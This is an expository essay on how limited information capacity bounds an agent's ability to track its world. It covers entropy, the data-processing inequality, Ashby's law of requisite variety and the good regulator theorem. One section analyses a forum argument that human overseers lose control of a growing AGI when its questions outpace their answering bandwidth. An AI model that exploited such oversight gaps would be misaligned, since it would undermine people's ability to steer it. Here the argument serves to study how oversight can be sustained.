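# How far limited information capacity bounds an agent's ability to track its environment

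## What it means for an agent to be smaller than its world

An agent, in the broad sense used in cybernetics and artificial intelligence, is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal, such as a thermostat, a bacterium, a trading program or a person. Every agent senses only a small part of its world, remembers only a small part of what it senses, and can respond in only a limited number of ways. Several bodies of theory deal with the limits that follow, including W. Ross Ashby's cybernetics, Claude Shannon's information theory, control theory and, more recently, agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and what they can do. They all bear on how well an agent's actions can fit a world that takes many more than C bits to describe, when at most C bits about that world can reach those actions.

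*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and he can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might turn out to be playing. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it.

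Much of the standard theory is about agents like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent, considers every computable environment and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant are happy to work with impractical idealisations, but they worry that AIXI behaves well because it is much bigger than what it has to learn about. The ideal may therefore leave out what makes Emmy's position hard.

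*Embedded Agency* says that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A reader of the forum version objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can in principle represent the whole perfectly. Another reader replied that this works only for infinite sets, where a part can have as many elements as the whole. An agent with finite memory has too few configurations to do this. Suppose it has K possible internal configurations and, for each one, something outside the agent can be in either of two conditions. The whole then has at least 2K configurations, which cannot be matched one-to-one with the agent's K.

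The counting argument correctly shows that the agent can't tell all possible worlds apart, but it doesn't show how many of those distinctions matter for what the agent is trying to do. If the best action depends on one bit of a billion-bit world, an agent that gets that bit right loses nothing. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the instalment of the survey that deals with this problem, took the good regulator theorem from cybernetics to imply that a model smaller than the world cannot act optimally, which is too strong as a general claim. Counting also treats likely and unlikely configurations alike, even though a world with 2^100 configurations might spend nearly all its time in eight of them.

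### Entropy, mutual information and independence

Shannon's measure takes the probabilities into account. Treat the present condition of the world, the environment state, as a random variable W. Its entropy is

H(W) = Σ p(w) log₂ (1/p(w)),

the average uncertainty about W in bits, or roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes on average to pin W down. If W has four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, then H(W) is 1.75 bits. Four equally likely values would give 2 bits, the most that four values can give.

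Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty on learning something else, here the agent's action A:

I(W;A) = H(W) − H(W|A),

where H(W|A) is the average uncertainty about W that remains for someone who knows A. Let W be a fair coin, and let the action match it nine times out of ten. Then H(W|A) is 0.47 bits and I(W;A) is 0.53 bits. (So 90% accuracy on a one-bit question is worth only about half a bit, which surprises most people the first time they work it out.)

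A single observation can leave an agent less certain, but averaged over everything it might have observed, its uncertainty never goes up. In an example adapted from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, an alarm rings if either of two independent fair switches is on. The alarm rings with probability 3/4, so the uncertainty about it is 0.81 bits. Learning that the first switch is off raises the uncertainty to one bit, while learning that it is on removes the uncertainty entirely. The average uncertainty after checking the first switch is therefore half a bit, and the mutual information between that switch and the alarm is 0.31 bits.

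I(W;A) is zero exactly when W and A are independent, meaning that p(w,a) = p(w)p(a) for every pair of values. If the agent ignores W and tosses its own fair coin, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4 and the mutual information is zero. An action that never varies also gives zero. Both policies are blind, meaning that the action is independent of the environment state; a policy is sighted if I(W;A) is above zero. Blindness is a statistical property, so a blind agent may still use W to produce its action. For example, it could read W perfectly and then use a secret fair coin to decide whether to reverse its response, which would make its action independent of W.

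### Why the narrowest stage sets the limit

Between the world and the action lie a sensor and a memory. Write O for the observation and M for the content of memory, and suppose that information flows only one way along the chain

W → O → M → A,

so that each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The data-processing inequality states that no step along such a chain can add information about where the chain began: I(W;A) ≤ I(W;O). The proof splits the same quantity, I(W;O,A), in two ways:

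Because A has no link to W except through O, I(W;O,A) = I(W;O) + I(W;A|O) = I(W;O). Because mutual information is never negative, we also have I(W;O,A) = I(W;A) + I(W;O|A) ≥ I(W;A). Therefore I(W;A) ≤ I(W;O).

Now define the capacity of a stage as the most mutual information it can pass between what enters it and what leaves it, whatever the probabilities of its inputs. Mutual information is symmetric, so the inequality works along the chain in either direction, and the bound on the whole agent takes two lines:

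I(W;A) ≤ I(W;O) ≤ C(sensor), and I(W;A) ≤ I(O;A) ≤ I(O;M) ≤ C(memory);
I(W;A) ≤ I(M;A) ≤ C(action).

If a world has 40 bits of entropy and an agent in it has a sensor that passes 20 bits, a memory with 32 configurations (5 bits) and a choice of four actions (2 bits), then I(W;A) is at most 2 bits. Someone who saw only the action would still have at least 38 bits of uncertainty about the world. Doubling the sensor's resolution would not change either bound.

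The narrowest stage sets an upper limit on how much information gets through, but several noisy stages in a row usually pass less than that. Suppose the sensor and the memory each flip a fair one-bit signal 10% of the time, and the action copies the memory exactly. Each noisy stage alone passes 0.53 bits. Together they flip the signal 18% of the time and pass 0.32 bits. MIT OpenCourseWare gives a tighter bound for such cases, in which a second stage with error rate δ passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information that reaches it. In this example, the bound is 64% of 0.53, or 0.34 bits, close to the actual 0.32.

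The sensor limit applies to the total only if the chain is complete, meaning that all information about the current state reaches the action through the current reading. If the agent's memory already holds yesterday's weather, and weather tends to persist, some information about today's weather reaches the action without passing through today's reading. The limits on memory and action still apply in that case. C is also an amount per action, so ten successive choices among four actions can carry up to 20 bits in total about a state that does not change while the agent acts.

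### Four limits called "bounded"

Writers who call an agent bounded may have any of several limits in mind, and these cap different quantities.

Sensor bandwidth limits I(W;O), the information in a new reading. A memory with K configurations can hold at most log₂ K bits about the agent's past. The number of available actions limits I(W;A) directly, because a choice among m actions has an entropy of at most log₂ m bits. An on/off thermostat therefore passes at most one bit per decision, however good its thermometer is.

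The length of an agent's program limits how much information the choice of program can carry, but it puts no comparable limit on I(W;A). There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits, so which one an agent runs carries less than L + 1 bits about anything, including the kind of world its designer or its training fitted it for. But even a one-line program that copies the sensor to the motor passes on everything the sensor delivers. A gigabyte of lookup tables behind a one-bit sensor passes on at most one bit per reading if the agent remembers nothing.

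Other papers describe an agent's limits differently. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) names memory, computation and bandwidth as the three constraints on any physical agent, and concludes that such an agent cannot keep a one-to-one match with the world. Shannon's measures do not capture the computation constraint at all. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an environment with a short description may still take extensive computation to predict. An agent that has the description but lacks the time to compute is still uncertain about the future. H(W) does not include this uncertainty, because entropy is calculated as if anything that follows from known facts were already known. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a "bounded" agent by its performance. Its failure rate must stay within a set margin of the best possible for goals up to a certain depth,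 and an agent with unlimited memory could meet that standard.

### Three meanings of tracking

"Tracking the environment" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the agent's actions carry information about the state, so that I(W;A) is high. It can mean that the agent keeps outcomes within a narrow range, as a regulator does, so that the entropy H(Y) of the outcome Y is low. Or it can mean that the agent earns a high reward. These meanings differ, as the example of a thermostat shows, though they are often treated as one.

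A house has an outdoor sensor and a heater. Each day is equally likely to be cold or mild. Without heating, the house settles at 12 °C on a cold day and 20 °C on a mild one. The heater can add 0, 8 or 16 degrees. The occupant wants 20 °C, and each day at that temperature earns one point. W is the kind of day, A is the heater setting and Y is the indoor temperature.

| Thermostat | Indoors, cold day | Indoors, mild day | I(W;A) | H(Y) | Average reward |
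| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly wired | 20 °C | 20 °C | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Wires crossed | 12 °C | 28 °C | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Dial 8 degrees too high | 28 °C | 28 °C | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Heater stuck off | 12 °C | 20 °C | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Three of the four thermostats carry the full bit about the weather, but two of those three earn less than a heater that never comes on. The thermostat with its dial set too high regulates the temperature perfectly, yet the occupant is uncomfortable every day. The stuck heater also shows that an agent can hold information that doesn't affect its actions, because its sensor and memory may still hold the whole bit.

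Reward also depends on what the occupant cares about. If nobody is home on cold days and only mild days count, the stuck heater loses no reward, even though it ignores the weather and its outcomes vary as widely as any in the table. A capacity limit bounds only the values in the I(W;A) column. Deriving a limit on disorder or reward from that bound requires further theorems, including those about distortion (the loss from acting on imperfect information), and each has its own assumptions.

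### Knowing the state and knowing the law

The environment law is the rule by which states and actions produce later states. In the thermostat example, the law was fixed, with every degree of heating warming the house by one degree. An agent can be well or badly fitted to the law regardless of what it senses about the present state. A thermostat with crossed wires has full information about the state, but its policy is wrong for the law.

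*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that always sees exactly which of n states it is in and chooses among m actions. The law, a table giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, is uncertain, with a uniform prior over all such tables. For rewards that depend on the state, the paper proves that almost every law has exactly one best policy among those that assign a fixed action to each state, and that each of these mⁿ policies is best under an equal share of the laws. Learning which policy is best therefore gives n log₂ m bits about the law. For example, three states and two actions allow eight policies, so learning the best one gives 3 bits.

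Two of those eight never vary: one always takes the first action, the other always the second. If either happens to be the best policy, learning so still yields 3 bits about the law, yet its actions carry no information at all about the state. So a policy can be blind and still encode as much about the law as any of its rivals. (Harwood and colleagues call the law "the environment", so a reader in a hurry could easily mistake their mutual information between environment and policy for I(W;A).)

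The two kinds of information can also differ greatly in size. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than the world might contain the right model of it, in the sense that it has the true physics and the initial conditions but can work out the consequences only very roughly. They call the doubt that results from this shortage of computation logical uncertainty. More commonly, an agent has a good grasp of the rules but no access to most of the present facts, like a poker player who can't see the other hands.

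How much an agent can learn from a sensor also depends on how long the thing being measured stays the same. A one-bit sensor that takes a reading every minute delivers up to 525,600 bits in a year, and all of them can bear on a law that doesn't change, provided the agent has the memory to store what it learns. Readings of a fast-changing state are out of date almost at once. When the agent's memory is too small even for the law, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) recommends that the agent keep revising an approximate solution as its experience changes, because it cannot learn the fixed best one. The paper also calls this "tracking", but it means revising the agent's policy rather than following the state.

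## Requisite variety: how many responses a regulator needs

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, published in 1956, an agent's limited range of responses limits how steady it can keep its outcomes. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states a thing has, or the logarithm of that number. He explained the law with a game played on a table of letters. A disturbance determines the row, and the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The letter in that cell is the outcome, and regulation is perfect if the same letter comes up every time.

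Some tables make this too easy. If one column has the same letter all the way down, the regulator can pick that column without looking. Ashby therefore began with tables in which no letter appears twice in the same column, so that under any one response, different disturbances always give different outcomes. Here is a small table of this kind, with six disturbances and three responses:

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
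| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | p | q | r |
| 2 | q | p | s |
| 3 | r | s | p |
| 4 | t | t | t |
| 5 | u | v | q |
| 6 | v | u | u |

Suppose there are N disturbances and m responses, and the regulator has a fixed response to each disturbance. A letter appears at most once in each column, so at most m disturbances can lead to it. If n different letters ever come up, they account for at most n × m disturbances. Every disturbance leads to some letter, so n × m ≥ N, and therefore

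number of outcomes ≥ N / m.

For the table above the bound is 6/3 = 2, but no regulator can reach it. Row 4 gives t under every response, no other row contains t, and no single letter appears in all five of the other rows, so at least three letters must occur. Three is achievable, because every row contains p, t or u. A regulator needs enough responses to regulate well, but having them doesn't guarantee that it will.

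With 64 disturbances and four responses, at least 16 outcomes remain. Eight responses would lower the minimum to eight, and keeping the outcome constant would take 64. Suppose a current pushes a boat between 0 and 63 metres off its line, in whole metres, and the crew can correct by 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres. If they always reduce the error to a multiple of four, 16 outcomes remain: 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 60. A crew that can correct by 0, 16, 32 or 48 metres can also reduce the outcomes to 16, from 0 to 15 metres. Both crews have reached Ashby's limit, although the first can still be up to 60 metres off course, because the limit applies only to the number of outcomes and not to how far apart they are.

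An agent can move and still keep an outcome constant. In one of Ashby's examples, a searchlight follows an aircraft. The beam swings through a wide range of angles, but the angle between beam and aircraft stays at zero. An agent that tracks a changing environment is therefore also a regulator, if the outcome is defined as the gap between the agent and what it tracks.

### The entropy form

Counting treats common and rare disturbances alike, so Ashby also proved the law for entropies. Let W be the disturbance, A the response and Y the outcome. Under the no-repeats condition, someone who knows A can work out Y from W and W from Y, so the uncertainty about each is the same. This gives

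H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A) = H(W|A) = H(W) − I(W;A) ≥ H(W) − H(A).

The first step in the chain is an inequality because knowing the action never raises the average uncertainty about the outcome, and the last step is an inequality because the action's information about W can't exceed the action's entropy.

The bound H(W) − I(W;A) depends on how much of what the regulator knows about the disturbance reaches its action, while H(W) − H(A) depends only on the variety of its responses. Suppose there are 64 equally likely disturbances, which have 6 bits of entropy, and four responses, which have at most 2. Even a regulator that sees every disturbance exactly leaves at least 4 bits of uncertainty in the outcome. If its sensor passes only one bit, at least 5 bits remain, and extra responses won't help. If it picks among the four responses at random, H(A) is still 2 bits but I(W;A) is zero, and all 6 bits remain.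 *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that H(A|W) is zero for a regulator that always answers the same disturbance in the same way, which makes the two bounds equal.

Rare disturbances matter less in the entropy form than in the counting form. If one of the 64 disturbances occurs 90% of the time and the others share the remaining 10% equally, H(W) is only about 1.07 bits. Four responses then reduce the entropy bound to zero, although at least 16 different outcomes still occur eventually.

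Since I(W;A) can't exceed the capacity C of the narrowest stage between world and action, H(Y) is at least H(W) − C. Ashby expressed this limit by saying that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's signallers can bring him 576,000 bits a day. Even if he knew every enemy move, he would leave at least 9.64 million bits a day of manoeuvre uncountered, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

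### Shannon's correction channel

Shannon had already proved a closely related result about noise. Ashby recalled in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) that he noticed the connection only after finding his law. In Shannon's set-up, a message crosses a noisy line, and an observer who sees both the input and the output sends corrections along a separate channel. According to the theorem, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, suitable coding can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if and only if the correction channel's capacity is at least equal to the uncertainty about the original message that remains after reception.

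Suppose the line flips one binary digit in ten of a message of fair coin tosses. The receiver's remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits per digit. A correction channel that carries one bit per digit would be enough, because the observer could resend the whole message. But the channel needs only 0.47 bits per digit if the observer encodes the corrections for long stretches of the message together.

Ashby compared the disturbance to noise and the regulator to Shannon's correction channel. Shannon's receiver must recover a varied message, while a regulator must keep an outcome constant, which Ashby treated as a message with zero entropy. The comparison is close, but Shannon's theorem also guarantees that correction can succeed when the channel has enough capacity. Ashby's law does not guarantee success even when the regulator has enough variety, as the six-row table shows.

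### When the environment does some of the work

The law is a mathematical theorem, not a physical law, as *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) notes, so no new device can violate it. But it applies in full only where the no-repeats condition holds, and many environments don't meet that condition.

Suppose the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column. Each outcome can then account for k × m disturbances, and the minimum number of outcomes falls to N/(km). With 64 disturbances, four responses and k = 8, two outcomes may be enough. In the entropy form, someone who knows both action and outcome may still be unsure which of k disturbances occurred, so the bound becomes

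H(Y) ≥ H(W) − I(W;A) − log₂ k.

Ashby gave this extension himself. The repeats stand for disturbances that have no effect on the outcome whatever the regulator does, as when thick walls keep a house warm through a short cold spell. (The Touchette–Lloyd theorem, a later result, allows for this by comparing a regulator that uses information with the best one that doesn't.)

*Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) describes such absorption as passive regulation, or buffering, and writes the bound as H(W) − H(A) + H(A|W) − B, where B is the buffering. It calls the term H(A|W) the lack of requisite knowledge. That name is misleading, because the thermostat with crossed wires always responds the same way to the same kind of weather, so its H(A|W) is zero, yet its response is wrong every day. Ashby's law requires only that a regulator's responses carry enough information, while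 Conant and Ashby's theorem deals with what a successful regulator must know.

*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) objects that in Ashby's examples every disturbance needs its own reaction, whereas real systems can deflect small impacts without responding. The extension with k already covers much of this objection. The paper also argues that large changes in the environment need large responses, and that an agent that can make them can work from a coarse description of its surroundings. This point about scale is harder to answer. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) likewise argues that good control takes both variety and the right scale. The boat example shows why scale matters, because both crews use two bits of information but get different results. The crew with 16-metre corrections needs to know only which quarter of the range the error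 falls in, while the crew with one-metre corrections needs the exact remainder after dividing the error by four and gains very little from it.

A regulator also needs fewer responses when many outcomes are equally acceptable. If the boat is safe anywhere from 0 to 15 metres off its line, the crew with 16-metre corrections can always keep it safe, even though the entropy of the outcomes can be as high as 4 bits. Under the no-repeats condition, a regulator that must stay within g acceptable outcomes needs at least N/g responses, here 64/16 = 4. *What is a Systems Approach?* accounts for this tolerance by counting disturbances as one if the same response can counter them. By that count the boat faces four disturbances instead of 64, so the variety a regulator must match depends on its goal as well as its environment.

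### Can people steer a growing AI system?

A post on an AI alignment forum applies the law to human control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. In its hypothetical scenario, a team of people supervises an AGI and answers its questions in real time. The scenario generously assumes that the AGI reports truthfully, spots every potential problem and asks whenever it is unsure. Each question is a disturbance and each answer is a response. As the AGI system grows, it eventually asks questions faster than the team can answer them, because the team can think only so fast. People then lose control even though the AGI aims to keep them in control.

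A team that chooses among four answers once a minute supplies at most 120 bits an hour. If the system produces 600 unrelated questions an hour, each with four possible answers that are equally likely to be right, answering them all correctly takes 1,200 bits an hour, so the team falls short by at least 1,080.

Organisations face the same kind of overload. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that can deal with any one complaint but might miss its legal deadlines if a thousand arrive at once. The paper distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A person overseeing an assembly process too complex to follow may freeze and do nothing, and then I(W;A) is zero however many controls are within reach. These examples are illustrations rather than measurements, and they don't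 show that the demand on human overseers must keep growing.

The forum argument needs that premise. The number of disturbances that matter has to keep rising, and a larger system doesn't necessarily face more of them. An AGI that runs a thousand identical factories may have no more questions for people than one that runs ten. The questions also have to require different answers. If a standing rule settles nine in ten of the 600 questions, the team can handle the other 60. The argument also requires that no other person or machine is available to handle the excess, and that people need to keep steering the system instead of giving their instructions once.

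The post allows for several ways around this limit. People might find ways to think faster. The number of important decisions per hour might stay roughly constant, though the post says, without arguing for it, that this would take extreme luck. Or a finite amount of information about what people want might be enough for the AGI to need no further supervision. That amount could be small if the AGI's concepts resemble human ones. It could also be about as large as a description of a human brain, in which case the AGI might have to consult simulated people on major decisions.

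The last of these exceptions fits Ashby's account of control, in which a controller chooses the target and a regulator counters the disturbances to reach it. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances are. Choosing one of 1,024 targets takes 10 bits, whether the regulator then faces a hundred disturbances or a billion. People who set an AI system's goals wouldn't have to match the variety of everything it deals with, because the system's sensors would track the state of the world.

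Ashby thought a ruler could regulate much less in person. He wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany, as opposed to his formal authority, was that of one man. The rest depended on the people who carried out his orders. With an AI system, the rest would depend on the system pursuing the target that people chose. Ashby assumed this in his account, and the law of requisite variety does not establish it. People who wanted to check would need enough information about the system's behaviour to tell whether it was obeying, which could be far less than they would need to make its decisions themselves.

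## What a successful regulator must know about its system

Ashby's law quantifies the information that must reach a regulator's action, but it doesn't specify what that information should be about or how the regulator should use it. Conant and Ashby (1970) took up these questions in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* and concluded that a good regulator, whether a control tower or a brain, has to model its system. Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists still cite the paper for that conclusion, but its theorem is much narrower.

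### The theorem and its proof

One of the paper's examples is a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary from shot to shot. Their effects on the bird and the gun make up the state W, what happens in the hunter's brain is the action A, and the two together determine the outcome Y. (Conant and Ashby wrote S, R and Z.)

A regulator could be called good if it always produces an acceptable outcome, such as a shot that hits. Where outcomes are numbers, it could be called good if it keeps the average error small. Conant and Ashby mention both criteria but use a different one, the entropy H(Y), which also works for outcomes that have names but no numerical values, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

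They assume that W has fixed probabilities and that the regulator's policy p(a|w) can respond to W itself, so the regulator in effect sees the state exactly. They also assume that the outcome follows from state and action without any further chance, so that Y = ψ(W,A) for some fixed function ψ. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Y). The theorem states that the simplest optimal policies have the form

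A = h(W),

where h is a function. In other words, the regulator always answers the same state with the same action.

The proof depends on the concavity of entropy: a mixture of two different distributions has more entropy than the two have on average. Suppose that in some state w an optimal policy sometimes picks a₁, which leads to outcome y₁, and sometimes a₂, which leads to a different outcome y₂. Leave the rest of the policy alone, and let q be the share of these choices that go to a₁. Write P₁ for the distribution of outcomes if all of them went to a₁, and P₂ for the distribution if all went to a₂. The actual distribution is qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂, and for any q strictly between 0 and 1,

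H(qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂) > q H(P₁) + (1 − q) H(P₂) ≥ the smaller of H(P₁) and H(P₂).

So the regulator could lower the entropy by always picking a₁ or by always picking a₂, which contradicts the assumption that its policy was optimal. All the actions an optimal policy uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator can keep only one of them without changing H(Y), and the action it keeps for each state defines h.

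For example, suppose there are two equally likely states. In the first, the regulator can produce either outcome u or outcome v, and in the second, the outcome is always u. If the regulator always produces u in the first state, H(Y) is zero, and if it always produces v there, H(Y) is one bit. If it chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, u occurs three quarters of the time overall and H(Y) is 0.81 bits, well above 0.5, the average for the two fixed choices.

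"Simplest" here means only that the policy contains no needless randomness. Conant and Ashby accept that other regulators may do just as well without being models in their sense, but call them unnecessarily complex. So the theorem covers only the simplest good regulators, although the title claims it covers every good one. It still narrows the search for a good regulator, because with four states and three actions, a designer needs to compare only 3⁴ = 81 functions instead of infinitely many random policies.

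### What the function can leave out

Conant and Ashby's abstract calls the relation between regulator and system an isomorphism, which to most mathematicians means a one-to-one match that preserves structure. Their theorem gives only a function from the system's states to the regulator's actions, and such a function can assign the same action to many states, or to all of them.

Suppose a tank starts each day filled to a mark and then takes in 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres of rain, each with equal probability, so that H(W) is 2 bits. The regulator sees how much rain has fallen and sets a pump. Y is the final level relative to the mark. Here are four versions of the tank, each with an optimal policy that has the form A = h(W):

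| Tank | Optimal policy | I(W;A) | H(Y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pump can remove 0, 1, 2 or 3 litres | Remove what fell | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Pump can remove 0 or 2 litres | Remove 2 litres if 2 or 3 fell | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| As above, with an overflow pipe at the mark | Leave the pump off | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Pump disconnected | Leave the pump off | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The theorem counts all four regulators as models of the rain, even though two of them never respond to the rain. It therefore sets no minimum size for a regulator. It doesn't limit performance either, because "optimal" only means as good as the equipment allows. The disconnected pump is optimal even though it leaves all the disorder in place. Any such limit has to come from another result, such as Ashby's law, which explains why the small pump in the second tank can't do better than one bit.

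The third tank shows that requiring simplicity achieves little. The regulator could also run the pump whenever 2 or 3 litres fell, because the pipe would have carried that water off anyway. That policy passes on a useless bit about the rain, yet it still counts as simple because nothing in it is random. Thobani adds in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) that a noise-free regulator may be harder to build than one with some noise, so it isn't clearly the simpler design.

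Thobani's example of a constant regulator is a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. The golfer can fix the putter at 63 degrees without looking where the hole is. The angle is then a function of the hole's position, as the theorem requires, but it isn't a model of anything.

### Was it ever about models?

John Baez, a mathematical physicist, complained in a 2016 blog post that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and don't clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. He got stuck and guessed at the core of the theorem. A reply, *Homunculomorphisms • 1* (2016), suggested reading one of the paper's formulas in terms of Ashby's game on a table of letters. On that reading, the regulator's good moves are those that lead to a goal outcome, given the disturber's move. This makes sense of the formula, but the formula only defines success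 by a set of good outcomes. The proof never uses it, because by then Conant and Ashby have switched to defining success by entropy. Baez's complaint is a fair criticism of the writing, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to the paper's main claim. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he writes that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Modeling a system usually means reconstructing its variables or structure from information about them. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator does this, and a regulator that merely copied W to its output would count as a model. Wentworth also points out that the proof assumes perfect knowledge of the state, although the original paper's diagram shows the regulator receiving only the disturbance.

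Conant and Ashby can reply that they were open about their definition of a model. They discuss a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, a map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map, and find no natural line between models and other things. They remark that one could seemingly make their title true by adjusting the definitions. But this defence weakens what they wanted to conclude about brains. They hoped to predict what an experimenter could look for in a brain, and knowing that a function from states to actions exists doesn't help them predict anything about what lies in between.

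The objection about perfect knowledge is easier to answer. Suppose the regulator sees an observation O that contains enough information to work out W exactly, along with irrelevant detail. For example, if W is the weather, O might be a camera image that also shows the colour of a neighbour's car. Wentworth finds that the original proof still works, and thinks this is what Conant and Ashby intended. The simplest optimal regulator then acts on the weather and ignores the car. It behaves as if it had worked out W and then discarded O, though it need not do so internally.

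### Regulators that see only part of the world

An agent smaller than its world rarely gets enough information to work out W exactly. Wentworth deals with this case by replacing entropy with expected utility, the average value of the outcomes to the agent. After seeing o, the agent picks the action a that maximises

E[U|o,a] = Σ p(w|o) p(y|w,a) U(y),

where the sum runs over all states w and outcomes y, and U(y) is the value of outcome y. The observation appears in this formula only through p(w|o), the probabilities of the states given what the agent saw, which statisticians call the posterior distribution. If a falling barometer and an aching knee both imply a 70% chance of rain, they pose exactly the same problem and have the same best answers. An agent that took an umbrella for one and a raincoat for the other, when both serve equally well, would be unnecessarily complex. So the simplest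 optimal action is a function of the posterior.

Different posteriors can still lead to the same action. If an umbrella is worth carrying whenever rain is more likely than not, the agent carries one at either a 60% or a 90% chance of rain. One bit is enough to specify its action, however many weather conditions its sensor can distinguish. So this version of the theorem still sets no minimum size for the agent's model.

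Wentworth wasn't sure that the same result held for entropy, because the entropy of the outcome, H(Y), depends on the agent's choices across all observations. With expected utility, the agent can work out the best action for each observation separately. Suppose an agent receives one of two equally likely observations and can produce outcome u or outcome v after either. Whatever it chooses, the observation determines the outcome. But H(Y) is one bit if the agent produces u after one observation and v after the other, and zero if it produces u after both.

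Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, shows that the result holds even when the regulator sees only part of the state, such as the first five bits of ten, and when chance affects the outcome after it acts. Suppose the regulator mixes two actions on seeing o, choosing one with probability q. As before, the overall distribution of outcomes is qP₁ + (1 − q)P₂. If P₁ and P₂ have different entropies, the regulator does best by always choosing the action that gives the lower entropy. If they differ but have the same entropy, either action alone beats any mixture. If they are identical, q makes no difference and the randomness is needless. In the simplest optimal regulator, the action is therefore a function of the observation O. Harwood's proof doesn't need Conant and Ashby's assumption, made for convenience, that only one distribution of outcomes reaches the minimum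 entropy.

The step from observations to posteriors again uses the concavity of entropy. If two observations give the same posterior but the regulator responds to them with different actions, the effect on outcomes is the same as if it had made one observation and chosen between the two actions at random. Either this randomness raises the entropy, so the policy wasn't optimal, or the actions have identical effects and the regulator doesn't need to use both.

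Harwood stresses that this theorem is about behaviour, not internal structure. A regulator that computes probabilities can have the same inputs and outputs as one that looks up its answers in a table.

A commenter on Harwood's post doubted that any of these theorems is about regulation. A thermostat keeps a room at the temperature the user sets by sensing the temperature it controls, without modelling or learning anything, whereas the theorem's regulator never sees Y. The theorem also leaves out time, and low entropy doesn't determine where outcomes should settle. Harwood replied that the setting is a toy model, that a regulator which knows how the system works can predict Y without seeing it, and that one can imagine the process repeating at every step. He agreed that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal but isn't sufficient.

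Conant and Ashby thought feedback inferior because some error must occur before the regulator can respond, so H(Y) can't reach zero, but they held that their theorem covered it. When a cow's blood cools, for example, a centre in its brain increases heat production, but only after the temperature has dropped. Nerves in its skin, by contrast, detect cold air and prompt a response before the blood cools. For a thermostat, one way to apply the theorem is to treat the present room temperature as W and the temperature a minute later as Y. If the thermostat keeps H(Y) as low as possible, h is just its switching rule (on below the set temperature and off above it), so an engineer learns nothing from the theorem that isn't already in the wiring diagram.

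### A memory that must serve an unknown task

Wentworth's last repair gives the agent a reason to store something that deserves to be called a model. The agent sees O and stores some record M of it, and then O disappears. The agent learns its task T only afterwards, and T depends on W and not directly on O. It then chooses its action using only M and T. Wentworth requires the agent to make the best decision whatever the task turns out to be, and M to contain as little information as possible.

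Suppose the morning sky implies a 20%, 60% or 90% chance of rain, each equally likely. If the only possible task is to decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is worthwhile above 50%, the agent needs to remember only whether the chance was above 50%. This takes two memory contents, which hold 0.92 bits on average. Now add a second possible task, deciding whether to move a wedding indoors, which is worthwhile above 75%. An agent that remembered 60% and 90% as the same would make the wrong decision about the wedding in one of those two cases. To get both tasks right, the agent needs three memory contents, one for each posterior, which hold 1.58 bits on average.

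The general proof takes the same two steps:

- If two observations give the same posterior, they have the same best action for every task. A memory that stored them differently would hold information it didn't need, so the smallest memory merges them.
- If two observations give different posteriors, and the best action differs for at least one possible task, a memory that merged them would give the wrong action for that task after one of the observations. An optimal memory keeps them apart.

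M therefore distinguishes two observations exactly when their posteriors differ. It needn't store the probabilities as numbers, and any code with one symbol for each posterior will do. (The proof assumes that each task has a unique best action, which Wentworth regards as a convenience. With ties, the demand for a minimal memory does the same work.)

The set of tasks is rich enough if, for every pair of different posteriors that can occur, it contains at least one task with different best actions under the two. Bets can supply such tasks. If a ticket costs 75 cents and pays one dollar if it rains, someone who thinks rain is 90% likely should buy it and someone who thinks it is 60% likely should not. Any two different probabilities can be separated this way by a price between them. If W has many possible values, two different posteriors assign different probabilities to at least one value,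 and a bet on that value separates them. The number of tasks needn't be large. In the rain example two are enough, and so is one if it requires a finely graded answer, such as a forecast under a scoring rule that gives the highest average score for stating one's true probability.

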